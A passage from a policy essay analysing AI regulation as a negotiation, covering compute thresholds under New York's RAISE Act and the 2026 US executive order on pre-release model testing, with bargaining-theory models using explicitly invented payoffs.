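New York went through a similar negotiation in a few months. The version of the RAISE Act that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations that cost more than $100 million. A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety And Education Act* (2026) notes that this version also covered distilled versions of those models costing more than $5 million. Distillation means using a large model, or its output, to train a smaller one with similar abilities.

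Hochul had agreed to sign the act on condition that legislators amend it afterwards. The changes followed pressure from the technology industry, according to Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version follows California's law in which models it covers. The definition of these models in National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* has no separate clause for distilled models. The amendment also cut the maximum fines by 90%, so that a first violation now costs a company at most $1 million (it had been $10 million) and later ones at most $3 million (down from $30 million), according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

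Hochul presented the result as a "unified benchmark" for the leading technology states, in a statement carried by EIN Presswire's *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*. Uniformity helps companies that would otherwise have to follow two sets of definitions, and it makes the rule harder to attack as a patchwork. Achieving it meant dropping a clause aimed at one of the best-known ways to get around a compute threshold.

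### What outsiders can check

A threshold needs a promise attached to it, and the simplest is to give notice of a large training run. Outsiders can compare a company's notices with its chip purchases, electricity use and cloud provider's records. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) suggests going further, with anonymised reports of how much the largest data centres are used. Auditors might also send cryptographic challenges to chips at random. A chip that failed to respond in time might be busy with an undeclared training run.

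These methods are better at finding large amounts of computing than at showing what it was used for. A busy data centre may be training a new model or serving millions of customers with an old one. A company that owns its data centres has no landlord whose records an inspector could consult, so the government would need rights of access, which a voluntary promise to give notice does not provide by itself.

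*Certified Safe* proposes that developers should need permission as well. Before training a model above a large compute threshold, a company would give a regulator its timetable, its forecast of the model's abilities and evidence of its security measures, then wait for authorisation. An outsider could easily check whether the company had its permit, but would find it much harder to judge whether the forecast was honest, since even the developer may not know what the model will be able to do.

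Another promise is to reserve a share of compute for safety research. In July 2023 OpenAI pledged to give 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to a new team working on how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Fortune then reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI had never given the team anything close to 20% and had repeatedly turned down its requests for more.

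The wording of OpenAI's pledge would have caused trouble even if the company had meant to be generous. "Secured to date" fixes the total on the day of the promise. If a company had 50,000 chips that day and 500,000 two years later (invented figures), a fifth of the original total would be 10,000 chips, or only 2% of the later fleet. The pledge also didn't specify whether the team would get its share evenly across the four years or mostly at the end. Outsiders knew neither the total nor the amount the team received, so they learned of the shortfall only when people left and talked about it. A usable version would state the total, the yearly amount and what counts as safety research, and would let an auditor read the company's internal allocation records.

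Pauses are similarly hard to define. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on all developers to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter asked for a public and verifiable pause but did not define "more powerful". Belfield puts GPT-4 at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so a compute limit at that level would have been one way to make the request precise. An outsider might notice if a large cluster went idle, but a developer would more likely use the chips for something else. Then only someone with access to its systems could tell whether training had stopped. Anthropic later dropped its pledge to pause if its safeguards fell behind.

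A cap limits how much compute anyone may use, and its supporters disagree widely about where to set it. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements. In the four that give numbers, the absolute limit on a training run ranges from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, a factor of a thousand. Two of the four would ban the 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP model from the earlier example, and the other two would allow it with a licence or monitoring.

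Two of the proposals also limit computing speed, one to 10¹⁹ operations per second and the other to 10²⁰. A developer running constantly at the lower limit would need more than three years to reach 10²⁷ operations, compared with about four months at the higher limit. Inspectors can check a speed limit by counting chips and looking up what each can do, which is much easier than reconstructing everything the chips did last year.

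The pace of AI development became a subject of negotiation in 2026, as AI systems took on more of the work of developing their successors. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Besides the embedded evaluators that Anthropic pledged to host, he proposed that the industry coordinate its pace of progress and that countries cooperate. Anthropic did not commit to slowing down alone, which is understandable because a company that does so may lose its lead.

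An outsider would struggle to check a promise to slow down, because nobody has agreed on a unit for measuring pace. Training compute, an obvious candidate, would miss much of what worries people about automated development, because AI agents that write code and run experiments use compute at run time, which training thresholds don't count. A company could keep its training runs the same size and still speed up by running ten times as many agents. A pacing agreement would have to cover all the compute a company uses for research, and someone would need to see the company's internal records. Competitors who agree among themselves to slow down may also break competition law. Governments could offer them legal protection in exchange for access to those records.

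### Whether compute is a good enough proxy

Governments care about FLOP because it helps them estimate a model's risks. Heim and Koessler describe a chain of correlations: more training compute tends to reduce a model's errors in training, fewer errors tend to mean greater abilities, and greater abilities tend to mean greater risks. None of these links is perfect, so Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk.

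Critics think compute thresholds are becoming a cruder measure of a model's abilities, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. Suppose, for illustration, that the compute needed for a given ability halved every year. An ability that took 2 × 10²⁶ operations this year would take only 2.5 × 10²⁵ in three years, which is below a fixed threshold of 10²⁶. Sara Hooker, quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), calls hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

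Heim and Koessler reply that this is ordinary progress rather than evasion. With the methods available at any one time, a company can't easily stay below the threshold without getting a weaker model. That answer works less well for distillation. A developer can train one very large model, use it to train a small one, and release only the small one. The large model would still cross the threshold, so a company that trained both would still be covered. But a company that trains a small model on the public answers of another company's large model may never come near the threshold.

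Compute at run time is a bigger problem. A model can often do better if it reasons for longer or tries a question many times and picks the best answer. In an example from *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training when the model answers in one pass might need only 10²⁴ with enough extra work at run time. These figures are illustrative, but the laws the paper reviews would not cover such a model whatever the exact ratio.

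One possible fix is to count both training compute and run-time compute. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests a weighted sum of their logarithms, which it acknowledges is imperfect. Negotiators would have to agree on the weights. More importantly, run-time compute depends on what users do after release, so the sum would lose the main advantage of a training threshold, which is that developers can calculate in advance whether they will cross it.

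Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds mainly by arguing that they should serve only as a first filter. A threshold should identify models that deserve a closer look, and tests of those models' capabilities should then determine the safeguards. This handles false alarms well, because the developer of a harmless model that crosses the threshold can send a notice, run some tests and carry on. But a dangerous model below the threshold doesn't get the closer look. The filter probably misses more such models today than when Heim and Koessler wrote, because run-time reasoning has since become much more important. They had warned that pre-training might come to matter less.

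A compute threshold still catches the companies with the most resources, which is useful, and Ansari, who criticizes thresholds, considers them necessary but not sufficient. A sensible bargain would attach light duties such as notice to the threshold and give officials some way to cover models below it. In the EU, the Commission can designate models on other criteria. New York's distillation clause also provided a way to do this before the legislature amended the act.

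The 2026 US order used a classified test of cyber capability instead of a compute threshold. This approach is closer to developers' own rules. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all rely on capability thresholds, while regulators have used compute. A capability test can detect danger in a small distilled model, or in one that becomes dangerous only with long inference runs, provided that the testers allow for such runs.

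The disadvantage of a threshold based on a model's abilities is that a government can't measure an ability before it exists. If the developer doesn't come forward during training, officials may not know there is anything to test. With a compute threshold, a chip supplier or a cloud provider could tell them.

Developers might also prefer a public compute threshold, which they can check for themselves, to a classified benchmark. Officials could use both, relying on the compute threshold to learn that a large model was coming and on the classified benchmark to decide how closely to examine it.

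## How to find the zone of agreement and predict the deal

The windows proposed for the June 2026 order included 90 days and 14 days. Their midpoint is 52 days, but the signed text allows up to 30. Bargaining theory starts from what each side would gain or lose at a given window length, rather than from its opening demand. Governments and developers don't publish those gains and losses, so the example below uses invented ones.

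### An invented negotiation over days

Suppose one government and one developer are negotiating an access window of w days for one new model. If they make no deal, each gets 0 points. A threatened law or a rival's launch could change those zeros, but for now they stay fixed. The developer's payoff from a deal is

60, if w is 14 or less

60 − 2(w − 14), if w is more than 14

The 60 points stand for what the developer gets from cooperating, such as classified testing and better relations with officials. The first 14 days of testing subtract nothing, because the developer is still preparing for the launch. Each day after that delays the release and subtracts 2 points.

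The real negotiators argued about the same thing. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who lobbied for the shorter window, called the cut to 30 days a "game changer". In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *Why US President Donald Trump has issued order seeking oversight of AI*, he said AI companies could now run the government's tests alongside their other pre-release work without delaying their models.

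The government's payoff is

w − 20

so a window shorter than 20 days is worse for it than no deal. It would have to pay for staff and equipment, and the public might think it had approved a model that it had barely examined.

The developer will accept a window of w days if 60 − 2(w − 14) is at least 0, which means up to 44 days. The government needs at least 20 days, so the zone of agreement runs from 20 to 44 days.

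| Window (days) | Developer's gain | Government's gain | Product of the gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 60 | −6 | No deal: the government refuses |
| 20 | 48 | 0 | 0 |
| 26 | 36 | 6 | 216 |
| 32 | 24 | 12 | 288 |
| 38 | 12 | 18 | 216 |
| 44 | 0 | 24 | 0 |

(All figures invented.)

The developer would like to stop at 14 days, but the government would walk away. Inside the zone, every extra day helps the government and hurts the developer, so we can't use the zone alone to predict which window they will choose.

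### Nash's answer

The mathematician John Nash proposed a way to pick one deal. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, assumed that both sides are highly rational, equally skilled at bargaining and fully informed about each other's preferences. He then set out conditions that a reasonable solution should meet. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, a survey of the field, gives them as four axioms:

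- Pareto optimality: the parties don't settle on a deal if another one would be better for one side and no worse for the other.
- Symmetry: if the two sides are in identical positions, they gain equally.
- Scale invariance: measuring one side's payoffs in different units doesn't change the deal.
- Contraction independence: if some options disappear but the deal the parties would have chosen is still available, they still choose it.

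Nash proved that only one rule satisfies all four. The parties should choose the deal that maximises the product of their gains over having no deal. In the example, the developer's payoff simplifies to 88 − 2w, so the product is

(w − 20)(88 − 2w) = 2(w − 20)(44 − w)

This is zero at both ends of the zone and highest halfway between them, at 32 days, where the developer gains 24 points and the government gains 12.

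We can reach the same answer without multiplying the gains, a step that may seem arbitrary. Inside the zone, the government can gain at most 24 points and the developer at most 48. Scale invariance lets us measure each side's gain as a fraction of its maximum. On that scale the two sides are in identical positions, since any fraction one gives up goes to the other. Symmetry then requires equal fractions, and Pareto optimality requires the fractions to add to one. Each side therefore gets half of its maximum, which again means 32 days.

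Each side's points measure how strongly it prefers one outcome to another. They can't be compared across sides, so the developer's 24 points don't mean that it did twice as well as the government. If we doubled every number in the developer's payoff formula, it would gain 48 points and the agreed window would still be 32 days.

Attitudes to risk change the result. Suppose the developer is so cautious that it would be as happy with a guaranteed 12 points as with an even chance of 48 or nothing. If we represent this by using the square root of its points in the product, the Nash solution moves from 32 days to 36, because a developer that fears losing the deal will concede more to secure it. Kıbrıs gives a similar example, in which the European Union and a country hoping to join it negotiate over the tariff that the country may keep. When the country becomes more averse to risk, the tariff falls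 from a half to a third. A developer therefore has a reason to appear less worried about losing the deal than it is.

### A different rule, and why it can matter

*Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975) uses different axioms to derive a rule that each side's gain should be proportional to the most it could gain from any deal the other would accept. In the example, those maximums are 48 points for the developer and 24 for the government, so the developer should gain twice as much as the government. That happens at 32 days, the same as in Nash's solution.

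The two rules agree in this example because of its simple shape. Inside the zone, the developer loses 2 points for every point the government gains, so the graph of possible gains is a triangle. Rachmilevitch notes in *Bridging the gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solutions* that on a triangle, any solution with symmetry, scale invariance and a weak form of Pareto optimality gives each side at least half of its maximum. Neither side can get more than half without leaving the other with less than half, so every such solution gives 32 days.

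The two rules give different windows if we take Sacks at his word and assume the developer loses nothing in the first 30 days, but still loses 2 points for each later day. The developer would then accept up to 60 days. Nash's rule gives a window of 40 days, and Kalai and Smorodinsky's gives about 43. They differ because the developer can't gain more than 60 points, however short the window is. This limit doesn't affect the result under Nash's rule, because it only rules out gains the developer wasn't going to get. Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule bases each side's share on the most it could gain, so the limit reduces the developer's share.

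Both rules give a longer window than the 32 days in the first example, because testing now costs the developer less. Sacks defended the order by presenting 30 days as painless, but officials could cite the same claim when they next ask for more.

Kalai and Smorodinsky replaced contraction independence with a monotonicity axiom: if the possible deals improve in a way that leaves one side's maximum gain unchanged, the other side shouldn't end up worse off. Nash's rule can violate this. Suppose the developer's payoff originally fell steadily from 60 points at 20 days to 32 points at 44 days, and by 2 points a day after that. Nash's rule would give 44 days. The developer then reorganises its launch so that the first 30 days don't reduce its payoff, as in Sacks's version. Its payoff rises for every window between 20 and 44 days and falls for none, yet Nash's rule now gives 40 days, leaving the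 government worse off. Under Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule, the window lengthens slightly, from 42.5 days to 42.9.

A government that had helped pay for the reorganisation would have good reason to complain about Nash's result. Whether this counts against the rule depends on its purpose. Kıbrıs distinguishes between using a rule to predict what bargainers will do, which was Nash's aim, and using it to recommend a good compromise, as an arbitrator might. A result that seems unfair is a serious problem for an arbitrator, but it may still be an accurate forecast.

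### Taking turns, and the value of patience

Unlike either rule, the economist Ariel Rubinstein's model describes how talks proceed. Two sides take turns making offers, and every delay makes a deal worth less. A discount factor measures this loss. With a factor of 0.90, a deal worth 100 points now is worth 90 one round later.

Suppose the government and the developer are dividing the 24 days between the ends of the zone, and the government makes the first offer. We use invented discount factors of 0.95 for the government and 0.90 for the developer. Let x be the share of the 24 days that the government claims when it makes an offer, and y the share that the developer claims when it makes one.

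The government wants to claim as much as it can without being refused. If the developer refuses, it can claim y in the next round, which is worth only 0.90y to it now. The government therefore has to leave it exactly that much:

1 − x = 0.90y

When it is the developer's turn, the same reasoning gives

1 − y = 0.95x

Putting the two equations together,

x = (1 − 0.90) / (1 − 0.95 × 0.90) = 0.10 / 0.145 ≈ 0.69

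The government gets about 69% of the 24 days, or 16.6 days, on top of the 20 it needs, so the window is 36.6 days. The developer accepts the first offer. Rubinstein (1982), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, proved that this is the only outcome if neither side relies on threats it wouldn't want to carry out.

The more patient side gets a better deal because it loses less by refusing an offer, so the other side has to offer it more. If we swap the two discount factors and still let the government go first, the window falls to 28.3 days. The order of offers matters much less. With the original factors and the developer going first, the window would be 35.7 days, less than a day shorter than before.

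If both sides had a factor of 0.95, the government would get 32.3 days by going first, which is very close to Nash's 32. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986) showed in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* that the result of alternating offers approaches the Nash solution as the pressure to settle becomes negligible. They found the same when the pressure comes from a risk that the talks will collapse. This connects Nash's abstract conditions to a process that people might recognise as bargaining.

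Rubinstein also considered a version in which each side bears a fixed cost for every round, and its results are much more extreme. If the government goes first and its cost is even slightly lower than the developer's, it gets the whole zone. If its cost is slightly higher, it gets only an amount equal to the developer's cost. For example, if each round costs the developer the equivalent of one day of testing, the government would get a 44-day window if its own cost were equivalent to 0.9 days, but a 21-day window if it were 1.1. No outsider could measure these costs that precisely, so this version is of little use for forecasting.

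It is also unclear which side would be more patient in practice. A developer with a launch date usually wants a quick answer, and Anthropic had filed confidentially for a share sale the day before Trump signed the order, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Executive Order Signed* (2026). But under a voluntary scheme, a developer that tires of talking can release its model. The government then loses its chance to test before release, so delay may hurt the government more. The example's assumption that the government is more patient better fits a case like GPT-5.6, where officials were able to hold up a wider release.

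### Adding a second issue

The parties have to decide which models the window applies to, as well as how long it is. According to CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*, Sacks said the participants had agreed to apply the order only to models with a "meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", such as Anthropic's Mythos, and to exclude small updates.

The payoffs in this example are invented and separate from the earlier ones. The window can be 14 or 45 days, and the agreement can cover all new models or only those with a large jump in capability. With a 14-day window and the narrower coverage, the developer gets 40 points. A 45-day window lowers its score by 30, and covering all new models lowers it by 50. The government gains 40 points from the 45-day window and 20 from full coverage. To prefer a deal, the government needs at least 15 points and the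 developer needs at least 0.

| Window | Models covered | Developer | Government | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | Large jumps only | 40 | 0 | Government refuses |
| 14 days | All | −10 | 20 | Developer refuses |
| 45 days | Large jumps only | 10 | 40 | Both accept |
| 45 days | All | −40 | 60 | Developer refuses |

(All figures invented.)

Only the long window with narrow coverage is acceptable to both sides. It gives the government the term it values most and spares the developer the term that would hurt it most. A company can tolerate a long window if it applies to one launch a year and every minor update can still go out on time.

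If the parties settled the issues one at a time, they could easily miss this deal. If they first agreed on a 14-day window, the government would need full coverage to reach 15 points, and the developer would refuse. If they first agreed to cover every model, none of the proposed windows would be acceptable to both sides.

Meeting halfway on both issues wouldn't work well either. If each halfway term took half as many points from the developer and gave half as many to the government, the developer would end up with 40 − 15 − 25 = 0 points and the government with 20 + 10 = 30. Both would do better with the long window and narrow coverage, which would give the developer 10 and the government 40.

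Nash included an example of such trading in his original paper. Bill has a book, a whip, a ball, a bat and a box, and Jack has a pen, a toy, a knife and a hat. They have no money, so they can only swap. In the Nash solution, Bill gives Jack everything except the box and receives the pen, the toy and the knife. Bill gains 12 points and Jack gains 5. Bill gives up the ball even though it is worth 2 points to him and only 1 to Jack, because he values Jack's goods so highly that he needs to offer more in return. Governments and developers are in a similar position, since officials don't normally pay a company for each day of testing and have to offer other terms of the agreement instead.

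Some issues can't be divided, such as which of two governments tests a model first. In Nash's theory, the parties can settle such an issue by lottery, with each side valuing the lottery at its average payoff. The US and UK governments probably wouldn't use a lottery, but they could take turns testing new models first, which would have much the same effect.

The reported history of the June order looks less like a trade. A source told Axios that Sacks had secured the shorter window, the voluntary form and the restriction to advanced models, while some others had pushed for a mandatory scheme (*Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*, 2026). If so, those who wanted stricter review gave way on all three terms. They may have received something in return that the source didn't mention, or had a weak alternative to signing.

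### What the calculations leave out

Kıbrıs notes that estimating the payoffs takes an empirical study of how each side values every possible agreement. Small errors in these estimates can greatly change the predicted deal. In the first example, each extra day lowered the developer's payoff by 2 points. If the true loss were 3 points, the zone would end at 34 days and Nash's rule would predict a 27-day window. If it were 1 point, the zone would end at 74 days and the predicted window would be 47 days. That 20-day range is much wider than the gap between Nash's rule and Kalai and Smorodinsky's in any of the cases above, so a negotiator with a limited budget would do better to spend it on estimating these losses before choosing a rule.

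Anyone can choose payoffs that produce a number near the right one, so the closeness of the example's 32 days to the order's 30 is little evidence that the method works. A proper test would need payoffs measured before the deal and clear knowledge of the final terms.

Treating each side as a single actor is also a simplification. Tech Times, citing Semafor, reported that OpenAI supported the original order with its 90-day window, while Elon Musk and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called Trump to oppose it. If the government in the first example wanted one rule for two developers, and the second developer would accept no more than 25 days, the zone of agreement for all three would shrink from 20–44 days to 20–25. The government could get a longer window only by letting the second developer stay out.

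Governments can also be divided internally. Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) describes an administration split over how to approach AI. According to Tech Times, national security officials had sought the 90 days, while a shorter window had support at the National Economic Council and among the vice president's staff. If, in the first example, one department refused to sign anything under 35 days and another refused anything over 30, the government couldn't make an offer, even though the developer would accept both 30 and 35.

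The office that negotiates may not control the next set of terms. CAISI announced its new testing agreements in May 2026 and was told to take the announcement down soon afterwards, while the White House worked on the order, according to a person quoted in Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026). The order then gave CAISI no role. A single payoff formula for "the government" can't represent an office that makes a deal and then loses its role.

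These theories also make agreement look too easy. In Rubinstein's game with known payoffs, the two sides take turns making offers, and the other side accepts the first one immediately. In Washington, either side could make an offer at any time or stop talking, and Trump called off the May signing ceremony hours before it was due to start, after the calls from Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks. Usher (2010), in *Three Papers on Bargaining*, argues that the theories' assumptions are so unrealistic that they should, if anything, reduce our confidence that people will reach a deal. He thinks experience gives us better grounds for that confidence.

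That criticism is fair if we treat 32 or 36.6 days as a forecast. It applies much less to the point about trading across issues or to the zone of agreement, which depends only on each side refusing any deal that is worse for it than no deal. Both results would hold under almost any procedure.

Usher also points out that Nash's solution includes fairness through its symmetry axiom. When two people are dividing money and care only about the amount, the axiom alone requires an equal split. Someone who rejects equal splits has no reason to accept the rest of Nash's solution. Usher adds that people may choose an equal split because it is the one rule that everyone recognises, so a sense of fairness can settle a negotiation that self-interest alone would not.

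But there are several ways to split a deal equally, and each side can call its favourite one fair. In the first example, dividing the days in the zone equally gives 32 days. Giving both sides the same number of points, 16 each, gives 36 days, although that answer would change if we measured one side's payoffs in different units. The midpoint between the public demands of 14 and 90 days is 52 days, which the developer in the example would reject.

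Routinely splitting the difference also rewards exaggeration. Usher imagines someone who claims a third of a neighbour's land without any right to it and settles for a sixth. Likewise, an official who expects to meet the developers halfway has a reason to ask for 90 days when 45 would do.

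## How threatened laws and competition change the deal

In the invented negotiation over an access window, both sides got 0 points if they failed to agree. But a real developer that refuses may later face a law, and one that accepts may lose customers to a rival that didn't. Both risks affect how willing the developer is to accept, so either can change the deal before anyone changes an offer.

### What a developer will pay to avoid a law

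Environmental economists studied threatened laws in the 1990s, when governments were signing hundreds of voluntary agreements with polluters. The standard model comes from Segerson and Miceli (1998), in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*. A regulator and a firm negotiate a voluntary cut in pollution, and if they fail to agree, the legislature may impose a mandatory one. If p is the probability of the law, the firm accepts any agreement for which

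cost of the agreement ≤ p × cost of the law

The working-paper version, *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (1997), reports that with a single firm, some agreement always benefits both sides, and that a more likely law generally leads to a more demanding agreement.

Fleckinger and Glachant (2010), in *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate*, explain why a firm and a regulator can both prefer a voluntary agreement to the chance of a law. Suppose, with invented figures, that cutting q units of pollution costs a firm q², and that a law requiring a cut of 10 units has an even chance of passing. The firm's expected cost is half of 100, or 50, so it would agree to a guaranteed cut of 7 units, which costs 49. The law would cut only 5 units on average. A guaranteed cut of 6 units is therefore better for both sides than waiting to see whether the law passes, and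 the regulator also saves the effort of getting it passed.

The same reasoning applies to the access window. Suppose that without a deal there is a 20% chance of a law that would cost the developer 100 points. No deal is now worth −20 to the developer, so it will accept any window for which 60 − 2(w − 14) is at least −20. The longest window it will accept rises from 44 days to 54. The government still needs at least 20 days, so the Nash solution moves from 32 days to 37. Each further ten percentage points of probability would add 2.5 days to the solution.

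If the law would also be worth 25 points to the government, a 20% chance of passing it is worth 5 points. The government would then refuse any window under 25 days, and the Nash solution would be 39.5 days. A government that wants the law gets a longer window than one that would pass it only as a punishment.

These figures assume that a deal removes the threat completely. The White House can't promise that, because Congress and the states can still pass laws regardless of what it agrees to. If signing only reduced the chance of the law from 20% to 10%, the developer's limit would be 49 days and the Nash solution would be 34.5 days. Developers therefore have reason to want a federal ban on state AI laws in any deal, but by June 2026 Congress had twice rejected one, according to Tech Times.

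### Where the threat comes from

Segerson and Miceli treat the probability of the law as fixed. In Fleckinger and Glachant's model, the regulator has to spend money and exert political effort to raise it, and the firm moves first. By making some cuts on its own, the firm leaves the regulator with less to gain from a law. The regulator then puts less effort into passing one, and the firm can negotiate a weaker agreement. Fleckinger and Glachant find that this self-regulation makes society worse off if the regulator then negotiates, but better off if the regulator can only legislate. The harm disappears if the regulator's effort affects how strict the law is instead of how likely it is.

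AI companies have tried to shape the voluntary rules that might replace laws. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, relays reports that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg pitched the September 2026 White House accord at a state dinner and then drafted it. Microsoft and Amazon attended the launch but did not sign. Zuckerberg may have had several motives, but a company that drafts the rules can leave out whatever it would find expensive.

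Lobbying also affects the threat of legislation. In *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats*, a contest between environmental and industry lobbies determines how likely the law is, and an agreement that improves welfare still emerges. Lyon (2000) is less optimistic, arguing in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* that voluntary agreements may be weak tools that governments use when political opposition has made a tax impossible. If he is right, a voluntary scheme may be a sign that the threat behind it was weak.

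India's government made its regulatory threats much less credible by backing down in March 2024. On 1 March, its IT ministry told AI platforms to get permission before launching "under-testing, unreliable" services. The ministry first explained that it meant large platforms, not start-ups, and Nasscom, the main industry lobby, asked it to drop the permission requirement altogether. The ministry revoked the advisory about two weeks after issuing it, as The Indian Express recounts. A developer that had watched this would probably doubt that the ministry would carry out its next threat.

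### When rivals accept the same terms

A delayed launch hurts a developer mainly because someone else may launch first. If all its competitors accept the same window, each day of delay should hurt it less. Suppose no law is threatened and the developer's loss per day falls from 2 points to 0.5. It will then accept any window up to 134 days, the point at which 60 − 0.5(w − 14) reaches 0, and the Nash solution is 77 days.

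| Situation | Zone of agreement (days) | Nash solution (days) |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 20–44 | 32 |
| 20% chance of a law costing the developer 100 | 20–54 | 37 |
| The same law is also worth 25 to the government | 25–54 | 39.5 |
| No threatened law; all rivals accept the window | 20–134 | 77 |
| No threatened law; some rivals stay outside (daily cost 1.5) | 20–54 | 37 |

(All figures invented.)

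The 77-day figure assumes that every extra day is worth as much to the government as the one before. Real testers would eventually run out of useful experiments. Still, in this example, the government would get far more from the developer by signing up all the competitors than by making a modest threat of legislation.

Signing up every firm is difficult, because a threat against a whole industry lets some firms rely on others. *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (Dawson and Segerson, 2003) gives an example with two identical firms that each emit 10 units of pollution. The regulator wants total emissions of 16 and threatens a tax of $4 a unit if they miss it. If both firms join the voluntary scheme, they cut 2 units each and earn $96 each. If only one joins, it has to cut 4 units and earns $84, while the other earns $100. If neither joins, the tax leaves them with $64 each. So one firm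 joins, because $84 is better than $64, and the other stays out, because $100 is better than $96.

In that example the regulator still meets its target because one firm can make up for the other. With AI testing, though, if OpenAI submits a model for twice as long, officials learn nothing more about an untested model from Meta. So a government would do better to threaten each company that stays out than to threaten the industry as a whole.

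If the government wants the same terms for everyone, the most reluctant company may determine them. *A Bargaining Model of Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Manzini, 2000) calls this the "toughest firm principle". The government could let that company stay out, but then the others would have a rival that launches without waiting for testing.

The government cannot bind some rivals. A foreign developer may refuse to take part, and anyone can download an open-weight model because its developer has published the parameters. If such rivals keep the daily cost at 1.5 points, the Nash solution is 37 days, and most of the benefit of getting the domestic companies to agree is lost.

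Outside rivals can also make testing less valuable. Suppose attackers could download an untested model nearly as good as the tested one, so that each day of testing is worth only half a point to the government. The government's payoff would be 0.5w − 20, and it would need at least 40 days of testing to cover its fixed costs. With the developer's original limit of 44 days, the two sides could agree only on a period between 40 and 44 days. But testing a domestic model can also reveal software flaws that any similar model could exploit, and an early warning is worth more if such a model is about to appear abroad.

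Competition also affects promises about compute. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, note that countries may regulate too little in order to outcompete their rivals. Their own model asks whether making compute more expensive for every developer would improve safety. Each developer divides its compute between performance, which helps it win the race, and safety, which makes a disaster less likely. If a developer scales up both uses of compute by a factor c, its odds of avoiding a disaster change by a factor of

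c^(α − θβ)

where α and β measure how quickly safety and performance improve with more compute, and θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. Take α = β = 0.5. If θ is 1.5, doubling all the compute multiplies the odds of safety by about 0.84, so a higher price for compute makes the race safer. If θ is 0.5, doubling it multiplies them by about 1.19, and a higher price makes the race more dangerous.

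A government that wants to restrain compute use across the industry therefore needs to know whether safety work keeps up with performance. It should also be careful about offering one company subsidized compute in return for cooperation. In the model, a very large subsidy lets one developer get so far ahead that it can concentrate on safety, but a small one can make everyone less safe. These results come from numerical calculations with chosen parameters, and nobody has measured θ for real AI systems.

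### How 90 days became 30

Threats and competition both affected the negotiation over the 2026 executive order. Officials began drafting the order because of Anthropic's Mythos, a model that can find and exploit software flaws, according to *Who killed Trump’s AI order?*, an AFP story in The Straits Times. OpenAI broadly supported the 90-day draft, while other companies wanted 14 days, according to The Decoder's *Trump pulls AI safety order after last-minute calls*, which cites Politico for OpenAI's position.

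Three officials briefed David Sacks in the week of the signing. He indicated that he could accept the order but pushed for a shorter window, according to the Washington Post's account in Mint's *Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks called Trump*. Late on 20 May he began to object, and the next morning he telephoned Trump, "unbeknownst to anybody", as one official put it in Lawfare. The White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start. Trump told reporters that he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China (Binkley, 2026, *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI*).

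Accounts conflict over who else spoke to Trump before he decided. The Washington Post, citing three people familiar with the matter, reported that Elon Musk and Zuckerberg had contacted him in the hours before the ceremony. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) also placed their conversations between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. Musk called the claim false and wrote that Trump spoke to him only after declining to sign. Meta also said Zuckerberg spoke to Trump only afterwards. Tech Times later presented all three calls as fact without mentioning the denials. The evidence for Sacks's call is stronger, but it comes mainly from unnamed officials.

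Sacks argued that companies would feel they had to get clearance, regardless of the draft's wording, and that a future administration could use the scheme against them. He also warned that reviews would delay small updates and help China. White House officials replied that the draft did not cover minor updates and that the order wouldn't bind a future administration anyway. Some of them feared that, without a review, China could use newly released American models to attack infrastructure.

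One senior official told Politico that all the companies had agreed to abide by the draft, according to The Daily Beast. Companies that had lobbied for 14 days could have agreed because they preferred 90 days to no deal. The draft also set 90 days only as a maximum, so agreeing to it did not commit anyone to the full period.

Trump signed the revised order in private on 2 June. It set a window of up to 30 days, and BGR found only one other notable change, which added the Commerce Secretary to the chain of consultation. Sean Cooksey of BGR, a former counsel to the vice president, concluded that Sacks had won the battle over the delay but "lost the war", because Trump signed practically the same document.

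This makes Sacks's gains look smaller than some reports suggest. An Axios source credited him with keeping the scheme voluntary, but the draft Trump rejected was already voluntary and ruled out mandatory licensing. Officials had also said in May that minor updates were exempt. Sacks may have influenced those terms earlier, but stopping the ceremony mainly cut the maximum by 60 days.

### Bargaining inside the White House

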